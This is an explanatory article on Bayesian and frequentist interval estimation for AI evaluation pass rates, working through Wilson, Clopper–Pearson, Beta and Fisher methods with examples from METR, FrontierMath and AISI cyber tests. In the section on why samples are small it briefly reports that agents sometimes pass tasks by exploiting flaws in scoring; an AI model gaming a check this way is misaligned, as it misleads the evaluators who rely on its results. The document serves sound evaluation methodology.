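# Estimating AI evaluation pass rates: Bayesian and frequentist inference with few tests, wrong models and adaptive testing

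## What a pass rate estimates, and what the two kinds of interval promise

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions, tasks or prompts and records how it does on them. Many evaluations report a pass rate, such as the share of coding tasks that a model solves or the share of dangerous requests to which it gives a harmful answer. Because testing is limited, a model that solved 7 out of 10 tasks might solve 5 or 9 of another ten similar tasks. The score alone doesn't show how far the observed rate is from the true rate, so evaluators use statistical inference to put a range on the difference.

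Frequentists treat the true pass rate as a fixed, unknown number and judge a procedure by how often it would give a right answer if the evaluation were repeated many times. Bayesians describe what they know about the pass rate as a probability distribution and update that distribution as results come in. The two approaches give nearly the same answers when there is plenty of data and an accurate description of how the results arose, but evaluations of advanced AI systems often lack one or both.

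### One table, three estimands

Suppose an evaluation has 12 items, each a single question, task or prompt. The model makes six attempts, or runs, at each item because its answers vary between runs. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
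| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model passed 36 of 72 runs, or 50%. The lopsided pattern is realistic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation nonprofit METR posts its current measurements, reports a similar split for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

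An estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate, and the 50% could estimate any of three such quantities. The bank pass rate is the model's average probability of success on just these 12 items, which form the question bank. The population pass rate is its average probability of success on all tasks of this kind, from which the 12 are a sample. The deployment pass rate is its rate of success on the work people actually give it.

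Researchers disagree about whether to estimate the pass rate over the question bank or over a wider population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues for the population. It asks readers to imagine a "question universe" behind the benchmark and to treat the average over that universe as the quantity of interest, because it measures skill apart from the luck of which questions the benchmark's makers happened to write. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, estimate the pass rate over the bank instead. They point out that benchmark makers often put adversarial questions and edge cases into a curated suite, so the suite need not represent any wider population of user queries.

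The choice changes the uncertainty even though the table stays the same. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and estimand over repetitions of the evaluation. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a rough 95% interval, meaning that over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the estimand.

For the bank pass rate, a repetition would use the same 12 items again, and only the run-to-run luck would change. If a model passes a share s of six runs at an item, the estimated variance of that share is s(1 − s)/5. This comes to zero for the eight items with unanimous results and to 0.044, 0.050, 0.050 and 0.044 for items 5 to 8. The sum is 0.189. Dividing by 12² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, and an interval from 43% to 57%. (That is a little too narrow,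 because six passes in six runs do not prove that the model always passes an item.)

For the population pass rate, a repetition would draw 12 new items, which might include six impossible ones instead of four. The standard error therefore depends on how much the item scores vary around 50%. Their squared deviations add up to 2.056. Dividing by 11 gives a variance of 0.187, dividing that by 12 gives 0.0156, and the square root gives a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The interval runs from 26% to 74%, more than three times as wide as before.

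An evaluator who ignored the items and treated the 72 runs as 72 separate tests would get a standard error of 5.9 points and an interval from 38% to 62%. That interval is too wide for the bank's pass rate and much too narrow for the population's. Unlimited runs on the same 12 items would reduce the bank's standard error to zero, but the population's would fall only from 12.5 points to 11.9.

A developer tracking successive versions of a model on one fixed suite can reasonably use the narrow interval, but anyone asking whether a model can do a whole class of tasks needs the wide one, which also requires a description of that class. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the revised suite measured a slightly different quantity.

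Neither kind of interval accounts for the difference between test tasks and the work a model does once deployed. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and calls them much "cleaner" than real paid work. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Adding a thousand clean tasks would narrow the interval for clean tasks but would not measure that drop.

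### The binomial model, the likelihood, the prior and the posterior

To go from results to an interval, a statistician needs a model of how the results arise. The simplest one for a single run is the Bernoulli model: the run passes with probability θ and fails with probability 1 − θ. If n runs are independent and share the same θ, the number of passes k follows the binomial distribution,

P(k passes in n runs) = C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k),

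where C(n, k) counts the ways to arrange k passes among n runs.

Suppose a model answers ten unrelated questions, once each, and gets seven right. The probability of exactly seven passes is 0.267 if the true pass rate θ is 0.7, 0.117 if θ is 0.5, and 0.057 if θ is 0.9. The likelihood is this probability as a function of θ, with the result fixed at seven passes. It ranks possible pass rates by how probable each makes the observed result, which is about 2.3 times as probable at θ = 0.7 as at θ = 0.5. The likelihood does not by itself give the probability that θ is 0.7.

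A Bayesian needs a prior, a probability distribution over the pass rate θ that describes what the evaluator believes before seeing the results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution over θ given the results. The arithmetic is easy for pass rates if the prior belongs to the beta family, whose two parameters work like counts of passes and failures. A uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After seven passes and three failures, the posterior is Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 67% and puts 89% probability on a pass rate above one half.

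Another evaluator might have expected a weak model and started from Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 30%. The same ten answers give this evaluator a posterior of Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 50%. With ten questions, the choice of prior therefore changes the estimate by 17 points. If the model had passed 700 of 1,000 questions, the two posterior means would be 70.0% and 69.6%.

### What the intervals guarantee

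A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. After seven passes in ten tests, with a uniform prior, the interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end runs from 39% to 89%. Given the prior and the binomial model, θ lies in this range with probability 95%, but someone who rejects the prior has no reason to accept that statement.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that produces an interval containing the true value in 95% of repetitions. One standard procedure excludes every pass rate that would make the observed result too surprising. For seven passes in ten tests, this gives an interval of 35% to 93%. At pass rates below 35%, the chance of seven or more passes is under 2.5%, and at rates above 93%, the chance of seven or fewer is under 2.5%. The calculation uses no prior.

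Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a procedure's interval contains the true value. With ten questions, you can calculate it by listing the eleven possible results. If the true pass rate is 70%, the confidence procedure just described gives an interval containing 70% whenever the model passes four or more questions. The model passes three or fewer 1.1% of the time, so coverage is 98.9%. This procedure keeps coverage at 95% or more for every possible value of θ, which means coverage is above 95% at many of them. The credible interval with a uniform prior contains 70% only when the model passes between five and nine questions, so its coverage at this value is 92.4%. At some other values its coverage exceeds 95%. The only frequentist guarantee for a 95% credible interval is that its coverage averages exactly 95% over pass rates drawn from the prior.

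A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, before the results are in, has a 95% probability of producing a range that contains the true pass rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) remark in *Position* that people commonly read a confidence interval as a credible interval. On that reading, "35% to 93%" means that the true pass rate lies in that range with probability 95%. The two meanings can differ sharply. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and return the whole range from 0% to 100% with probability 95%, and an empty range otherwise. Its coverage would be 95%, but an evaluator who saw the result would know whether it contained the true pass rate, because the whole range always does and the empty range never does. With sensible procedures, coverage and the probability given the result never differ so much. In large samples, confidence and credible intervals often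 have almost the same endpoints, so the misreading seldom does harm. A probability statement about the true pass rate requires a prior, however, and in small samples the prior matters.

### When the statistical model fits

Both guarantees depend on the model of the results. A model is well-specified if some value of its parameters gives every possible result the same probability as the process that produces the results. Otherwise, it is misspecified.

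The binomial model holds even when items differ widely in difficulty, provided the evaluator draws each item independently from the population and runs it once. Every result is then a Bernoulli trial with the population pass rate as its θ. The model fails for the table of 12 items because six runs of one item resemble each other. If all 72 runs were independent with θ = 0.5, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that an item's six results all agree, so we would expect about 0.4 unanimous items among the 12, but the table has eight.

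Evaluations depart from the simple model in many other ways:

- Items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage; Anthropic found that allowing for this can more than triple the standard error.
- Graders make mistakes: Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model versions that had a mathematics problem right once the research group had repaired its grader.
- An item is itself faulty, so that a capable model fails it for the wrong reason.
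- Analysts assume a curve linking difficulty to success, and the curve has the wrong shape.
- Evaluators, or their software, choose the next item in the light of earlier answers.
- Evaluators stop testing once the result looks clear.
- Developers try many prompts or settings and report the best score.

Very rare failures are easy to miss even when the binomial model holds exactly. An AI model that misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs will have no failures in 100 runs about 90% of the time.

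### Why the samples are small

Writing hard items takes expert labour. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the most difficult tier has 43 problems in the version of June 2026. Two of them are public, so scores normally use the other 41. Each problem is then worth 2.4 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 8 points if the problems are treated as a sample from a wider population. Checking the items is also hard. The June revision corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7 others.

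Cost limits benchmarks in other fields too. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts, annotated by law students and experienced attorneys at an estimated cost of $2 million, and a machine-learning benchmark built from 75 competitions.

Testing AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, is also slow. METR runs each task six times, for around 1,000 runs in all, and human reviewers then check suspicious runs for passes that the agent got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more per model. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Having so few long tasks makes results for strong models imprecise. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports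 that METR's interval for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 can complete ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since added harder tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes them as taking people far longer than those in the original suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

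Some question banks contain thousands of short questions, but they can be expensive to run. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in access fees for putting one model through HELM, a broad suite of language tests. Even a large bank may yield small samples when results are split by topic. In the earlier edition of FrontierMath that Bowyer and colleagues describe, about 300 problems fell into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

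## One model and independent questions: where the methods agree

Suppose an evaluator draws 30 items independently from a large population of tasks, runs a model once on each and counts 27 passes. The count then follows a binomial distribution, and the population pass rate θ is the only unknown. Four standard methods give a 95% interval for θ. Three of them nearly agree for 30 items, and all four nearly agree for 1,000.

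### Four intervals for 27 passes in 30

The Wald interval appears in most introductory textbooks and in several recent works on language-model evaluation. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If p is the observed pass rate k/n, the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

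For 27 passes in 30, p is 0.9 and the standard error is √(0.09/30) = 0.055. The interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, although no pass rate can exceed 100%. Capping the upper limit at 100% doesn't correct the lower limit, which is also too high.

The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate p, but the true standard error depends on the true pass rate θ. If θ were 75%, the standard error would be 7.9 points instead of 5.5, and a score of 90% would be only 1.9 standard errors from θ. The result therefore does not rule out 75%, even though the Wald interval excludes it.

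Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. The Wilson interval keeps every θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

so each candidate pass rate gets its own standard error. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

[k + z²/2 ± z × √n × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))] / (n + z²).

For 27 in 30, this comes to (28.92 ± 3.75)/33.84, or 74.4% to 96.5%. The interval's centre, 85.5%, is the score the model would have if the evaluator added 3.84 imaginary items and counted half as passes. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified this for hand calculation by adding two passes and two failures and then applying the Wald formula, which gives 73.4% to 97.2% here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Agresti–Coull interval for 40 or more trials because it is simple, and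 the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for fewer.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that uses binomial probabilities directly, gave the range of 35% to 93% for seven passes in ten. If the model passes k questions, the lower limit is the pass rate at which the chance of k or more passes is exactly 2.5%, and the upper limit is the pass rate at which the chance of k or fewer is exactly 2.5%. For 27 passes in 30, the limits are 73.5% and 97.9%.

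A uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which is Beta(28, 4) for this result. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval from 74.2% to 96.4%. Both limits are within 0.2 percentage points of Wilson's, even though Wilson's method uses no prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice and puts more weight on pass rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. Its posterior is Beta(27.5, 3.5), and its interval runs from 75.7% to 97.1%.

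### Perfect scores and large samples

The table gives 95% intervals, in percent, for the same result and for two others.

| Method | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 79.3 to 100.7 | 100 to 100 | 88.1 to 91.9 |
| Wilson | 74.4 to 96.5 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.0 to 91.7 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5 to 97.9 | 88.4 to 100 | 88.0 to 91.8 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 74.2 to 96.4 | 88.8 to 99.9 | 88.0 to 91.7 |
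| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 75.7 to 97.1 | 92.0 to 100 | 88.0 to 91.7 |

After 30 passes in 30 tests, the Wald standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 30 passes don't prove that the model never fails. The other three methods give lower limits close to 88.5%. The Wilson limit is n/(n + z²) = 30/33.84, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the 30th root of 0.025, and the uniform-prior limit is the 31st root of 0.025.

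The Jeffreys limit is higher, at 92.0%, because the prior favours pass rates near 100%. Brown and colleagues consider this too optimistic, so after a perfect score their modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, which is 88.4% here.

Perfect scores are common in evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues plotted intervals for a 20-question test in which AI agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals went past the ends of the scale and others had no width. The same happened with a set of 15 competition mathematics problems.

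Some recent evaluations use Wilson intervals for this reason. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, explains the choice with the example of 180 results out of 180, where the Wald interval has zero width and the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for how often language models took various protective steps in one scenario. With 30 responses per condition, many of its intervals run from 88.6% to 100%. The paper notes that these intervals describe variation within that scenario and do not support conclusions about how the models behave in others.

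With 900 passes in 1,000 questions, the intervals from any two methods differ by at most 0.2 percentage points at either end, so an evaluator with a thousand independent questions can use any of the methods.

### Why they converge

Clopper–Pearson and the Beta posterior are closely related even in small samples. Imagine generating n random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting each number below θ as a pass. The count follows the binomial distribution. It is at least k exactly when the k-th smallest number is below θ, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Therefore

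P(k or more passes, given θ) = P(a Beta(k, n − k + 1) variable is below θ).

Setting this probability to 2.5% shows that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1). By the same argument, the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For 27 passes in 30, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit comes from Beta(27, 4) and the upper limit from Beta(28, 3), while the uniform-prior posterior is Beta(28, 4). In effect, the Clopper–Pearson method adds one imaginary failure for the lower limit and one imaginary pass for the upper limit, while a uniform prior adds one of each for both limits. The uniform-prior interval therefore always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, and so does the Jeffreys interval, which adds half a pass and half a failure. One imaginary item changes the limits visibly when there are 30 real items, but hardly at all when there are 1,000.

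More generally, the methods agree because the posterior approaches a normal distribution as results accumulate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). For a pass rate, that distribution is centred on the observed rate p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), the Wald standard error. A 95% credible interval then has nearly the same endpoints as a 95% confidence interval, and its coverage approaches 95%.

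This is because the logarithm of the posterior is the sum of one term for each result and a single term for the prior, so the prior makes up a smaller part of the total as the number of results grows. The likelihood also becomes a narrower peak. One standard error is 5.5 percentage points after 27 passes in 30, but 0.95 points after 900 in 1,000. Any smooth prior is nearly flat over so short a range, so it multiplies the likelihood of every plausible pass rate by about the same number, which cancels when the posterior is rescaled to a total probability of 1. Close to its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is almost a parabola, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution, whose logarithm is a parabola.

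The theorem has conditions:

- The statistical model must be right. If it is wrong, the posterior still narrows, but its width may not match the real sampling error.
- The true value must lie inside the possible range and not at its edge. If a model's true pass rate is exactly 100%, the posterior piles up against that limit and never becomes bell-shaped.
- The prior must be smooth and above zero around the true value. An evaluator whose prior rules out every pass rate above 80% will never conclude that the rate is 90%, whatever the results.
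- The number of unknowns must stay fixed as results come in. A model that adds a new unknown for every new item does not meet this condition.
- Different values of the unknowns must give different probabilities to the results, and those probabilities must change smoothly with the unknowns.

The theorem does not give a sample size at which the approximation becomes good, and that size can be very large for pass rates near 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval, meaning how often it contains the true rate, when that rate is 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly with the sample size to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the interval after exactly one success just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials but ends just below it with 592. Exactly one success occurs about 15% of the time, so coverage drops by about 15 percentage points.

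### How much the prior matters

The next table shows the posterior mean and 95% credible interval for three priors when the model passes 90% of its items. The informative prior, Beta(3, 7), comes from the evaluator who expected a weak model.

| Prior | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 | 270 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 83.3% (58.7 to 97.7) | 87.5% (74.2 to 96.4) | 89.7% (86.1 to 92.9) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 86.4% (61.9 to 98.9) | 88.7% (75.7 to 97.1) | 89.9% (86.2 to 93.0) |
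| Informative, Beta(3, 7) | 60.0% (38.4 to 79.7) | 75.0% (60.7 to 87.0) | 88.1% (84.2 to 91.4) |

For a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean is (k + a)/(n + a + b), a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate in which the prior counts as a + b items. The informative prior counts as ten items, so it has half the weight when n is 10, a quarter when n is 30 and about 3% when n is 300. The uniform prior counts as two items and the Jeffreys prior as one.

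Switching between the uniform and Jeffreys priors changes the estimate by three points with ten items and by a fraction of a point with 300. The informative prior has a much larger effect, and with 10 or 30 items its interval excludes the observed rate of 90%. That could be an improvement if the evaluator has good evidence that similar models pass about 30% of such tasks and this one got lucky, but it could be a serious error if the model is new and the old evidence does not describe it. The evaluator cannot tell which from the results alone, so anyone using an informative prior with few items should also report the interval from a uniform or Jeffreys prior.

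Malay Ghosh gives a technical argument for the Jeffreys prior in a comment published with the article by Brown and colleagues. For a single unknown, it is the only prior whose one-sided credible intervals have frequentist coverage equal to their stated probability, up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample grows. This result holds strictly for continuous data, and counts of passes need some adjustment. Ghosh also doubts that the pass-rate problem needs such a special prior. Any Beta(a, a) prior pulls the estimate from p towards one half, and he suspects that this pull is why the intervals perform well.

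### The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues

In their position paper, Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. Their evidence comes from simulated evaluations, where they know the true pass rate and can check whether each interval contains it.

In the simplest setting, they drew 100 true pass rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. For every evaluation, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

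Bowyer and colleagues compared Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, uniform-prior Beta and bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the pass rates in new samples of the same size, drawn with replacement from the observed results. They drew 10,000 samples for each bootstrap interval.

The 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often in smaller samples. The bootstrap also did badly. Like Wald, it gives an interval of zero width after a perfect score, because every new sample drawn from 30 passes also consists of 30 passes. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at every sample size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

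In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warned researchers against bootstrap intervals. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Bowyer and colleagues then tested harder settings. In one, the clustered setting, questions came in groups. The model had an overall pass rate θ, and each group had its own rate, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). A small d means that groups differ greatly. The standard frequentist correction uses a standard error that allows for clustering, but its intervals still had too little coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian analysis that included the groups reached the right coverage at all sample sizes. For this analysis, they drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighted each pair by the probability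 of the observed group totals given that pair, and took the interval from the weighted values of θ.

The researchers also compared pairs of models. When the two models' results were independent, Wald intervals for the difference in pass rates again had too little coverage at small sample sizes. They also tested the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of passing by the other's. The usual exact frequentist interval for this ratio was too wide to be very useful. With three items per model, 43.5% of these intervals were infinitely wide, and with 100 items 1.9% still were. When both models answered the same questions, their results were correlated, and every non-Bayesian method performed poorly at small sample sizes. A last experiment gave a similar result for the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that is not a simple average of passes and failures.

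The researchers recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for one model with independent questions, and Bayesian intervals for clustered questions and for comparisons between models. They accept that Wald intervals work for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they don't name a sample size at which Wald becomes safe, because it depends on the case and is hard to know in advance. They see little reason to risk using Wald intervals, since the recommended methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Their slowest Bayesian calculation took 200 milliseconds.

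### Average coverage and coverage at each pass rate

The Bayesian methods were bound to do well in these simulations because the researchers drew the true pass rates from a uniform distribution and then used that same distribution as the prior. In the harder settings, they also drew the simulated values from the priors that the analysis assumed.

In that case, the average coverage of a 95% credible interval must be 95%. Among the simulated evaluations that ended in 27 passes out of 30, for example, the true pass rates follow the posterior Beta(28, 4), and the credible interval contains 95% of that distribution. The same is true for every other count, so it is true overall, for any number of items. The main simulations therefore confirm that the Bayesian intervals are calculated correctly, but they do not show how the intervals perform when the prior is wrong.

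The results for the other methods are more informative, because nothing guarantees that a Wald or Wilson interval will have the right average coverage when pass rates are uniformly distributed. Brown and colleagues had already found both Wald's shortfall and Wilson's success in 2001. They also found that the Jeffreys interval's average coverage under the same distribution is very close to 95%, even in small samples. This was not guaranteed either, because the Jeffreys prior is not uniform.

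A model has one true pass rate, and the coverage at that rate may be well above or below the average. The table shows the exact coverage, in percent, of 95% intervals with 30 items at three true pass rates.

| True pass rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| 90% | 80.9 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 93.2 |
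| 95% | 78.2 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

When the true pass rate is 50%, all five methods have the same coverage. When it is 95%, the Wald interval misses the true rate more than a fifth of the time, almost entirely because a model with this pass rate has a 21% chance of a perfect score. Every method's coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, because passes come in whole numbers. Brown and colleagues found that with 100 trials, the Wald interval's coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. In *Confidence intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) also found that Wald intervals are longer on average than Wilson or Jeffreys intervals, except when the true rate is near 0% or 100%.

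The uniform-prior interval fails when the true pass rate is very close to 100%. After 30 passes in 30 tests, it ends at 99.92%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at the upper end. If a model's true pass rate is 99.95%, no possible result gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is zero. This barely lowers average coverage, since the uniform prior gives rates above 99.92% a probability of only 0.08%. But a very safe model may have such a rate. The example code printed by Bowyer and colleagues calculates this kind of interval. The fix is to set the upper limit to 100% after a perfect score and the lower limit to 0% after a score of zero, as Brown and colleagues do for the Jeffreys interval.

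Bowyer and colleagues tested wrong priors in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true pass rates from narrower distributions, centred near 50%, 83% and 17%. The credible intervals then tended to be too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the sample grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 evaluations for each, with similar results. In general, the Bayesian intervals did no worse than Wald intervals and often did better. In the clustered setting, the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to the stated level, while the other methods performed poorly in small samples. When two models answered the same questions, Bayesian and Wald intervals performed about equally if the models were equally good, and the Bayesian intervals did better as the gap between the models grew.

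These experiments support the use of a uniform prior, but they test only a mild kind of error. A uniform prior is vague, and a prior that is vaguer than necessary makes intervals too wide. A confident prior that is wrong does much more damage. For example, if an evaluator starts from Beta(3, 7) and tests a model with a true pass rate of 90% on 30 items, the 95% interval contains 90% only if the model passes 29 or 30 items. Coverage at that pass rate is therefore 18%, although it averages 95% over pass rates drawn from Beta(3, 7). The fixed-rate clustered experiments have a similar gap, because they still drew d, which controls how much groups differ, from the distribution that the analysis assumed.

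Statisticians disagree about which kind of coverage to aim for. Brown and colleagues want coverage near 95% and consider too much a fault, as well as too little. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". In comments on their article, George Casella objects that a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage at every true value, and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argue that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little. Average coverage is a reasonable target for someone who publishes hundreds of benchmark scores and wants about 95% of the intervals to be right. It is less suitable for a developer deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because coverage could be poor at that model's pass rate.

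Guaranteeing coverage need not make an interval much longer. Corcoran and Mehta examined two intervals that keep coverage at 95% or more for every true pass rate but are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 trials, these intervals were on average at most 2.5 percentage points longer than the Jeffreys interval.

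## Comparing two models, or one model with a threshold

Evaluators often need to decide something as well as estimate a pass rate, such as whether a new model is better than the last one or whether a dangerous capability has passed a limit that calls for stronger safeguards. With few tests, frequentist and Bayesian answers to these questions can seem to contradict each other. Most of the disagreement usually comes from the choice of test or prior and shrinks as data accumulate. But when the question is whether a pass rate equals one exact value, more data can increase the disagreement.

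### Three completions in ten against six in ten

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

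The standard frequentist method for such a small table is Fisher's exact test. The null hypothesis here is that both checkpoints have the same chance of finishing. The test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It holds the total of nine completions fixed. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine completions among twenty attempts, and in 31,060 of them the earlier checkpoint has three or fewer, so the one-sided p-value is 0.185. A two-sided test also counts results equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.37.

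With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(4, 8) for the earlier checkpoint and Beta(7, 5) for the later one, which gives a probability of 0.90 that the later checkpoint has the higher completion rate. One analyst could report "no significant difference, p = 0.37" and another "90% likely to be better" from the same twenty attempts.

Part of the gap comes from the two-sided p-value. The Bayesian analysis gives a probability of 0.10 that the earlier checkpoint is better, and the comparable frequentist number is the one-sided 0.185. Howard's *The 2 × 2 Table* (1998) explains the rest with a result that P. M. E. Altham published in 1969. Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the earlier checkpoint is better if the prior is Beta(1, 0) for the earlier checkpoint and Beta(0, 1) for the later one. Altham's prior gives the earlier checkpoint only an imaginary pass and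 the later one only an imaginary failure, instead of giving each checkpoint one of both, so it favors the earlier checkpoint. It is also improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite and it is not a true probability distribution. With 3 and 6 completions, the posteriors become Beta(4, 7) and Beta(6, 5), and the probability that the later checkpoint is better falls from 0.90 to 0.815.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the method. Each entry is a one-sided p-value or a posterior probability, in percent, for the hypothesis that the side with the lower score is really better. Howard took the middle column from a 1947 article by Egon Pearson.

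| Method | 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 | 3 of 18 and 7 of 12 | 20 of 100 and 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Normal-approximation test | 8.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Independent uniform priors | 9.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Independent Jeffreys priors | 8.8 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Howard's dependent prior | 15 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The normal-approximation test divides the difference in scores by its standard error under the null hypothesis. For the two checkpoints, the difference is 30 points and the standard error is 22. The result is close to that from Jeffreys priors in every column, and Howard shows algebraically why. The large gap for the checkpoints is therefore between Fisher's test and the other methods, not between frequentist and Bayesian methods.

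Statisticians have argued about Fisher's test for decades. The test takes the total numbers of attempts and completions as given, but AISI fixed only the attempts, at ten per checkpoint, and not the nine completions. Gelman (2009), in *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called Fisher exact test?*, calls the test "an exact solution to a problem you'll never see" and prefers to compare two binomial pass rates directly. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, defends both the test and taking the totals as given, and blames the criticism on an uncritical attachment to fixed significance levels. Those levels do cause trouble in small tables. Given nine completions in twenty attempts, a two-sided Fisher test is significant at the 5% level only if the split is 1 to 8 or 0 to 9. Equally good checkpoints would produce such a split 0.5% of the time, so the false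 positive rate is about a ninth of the nominal 5%.

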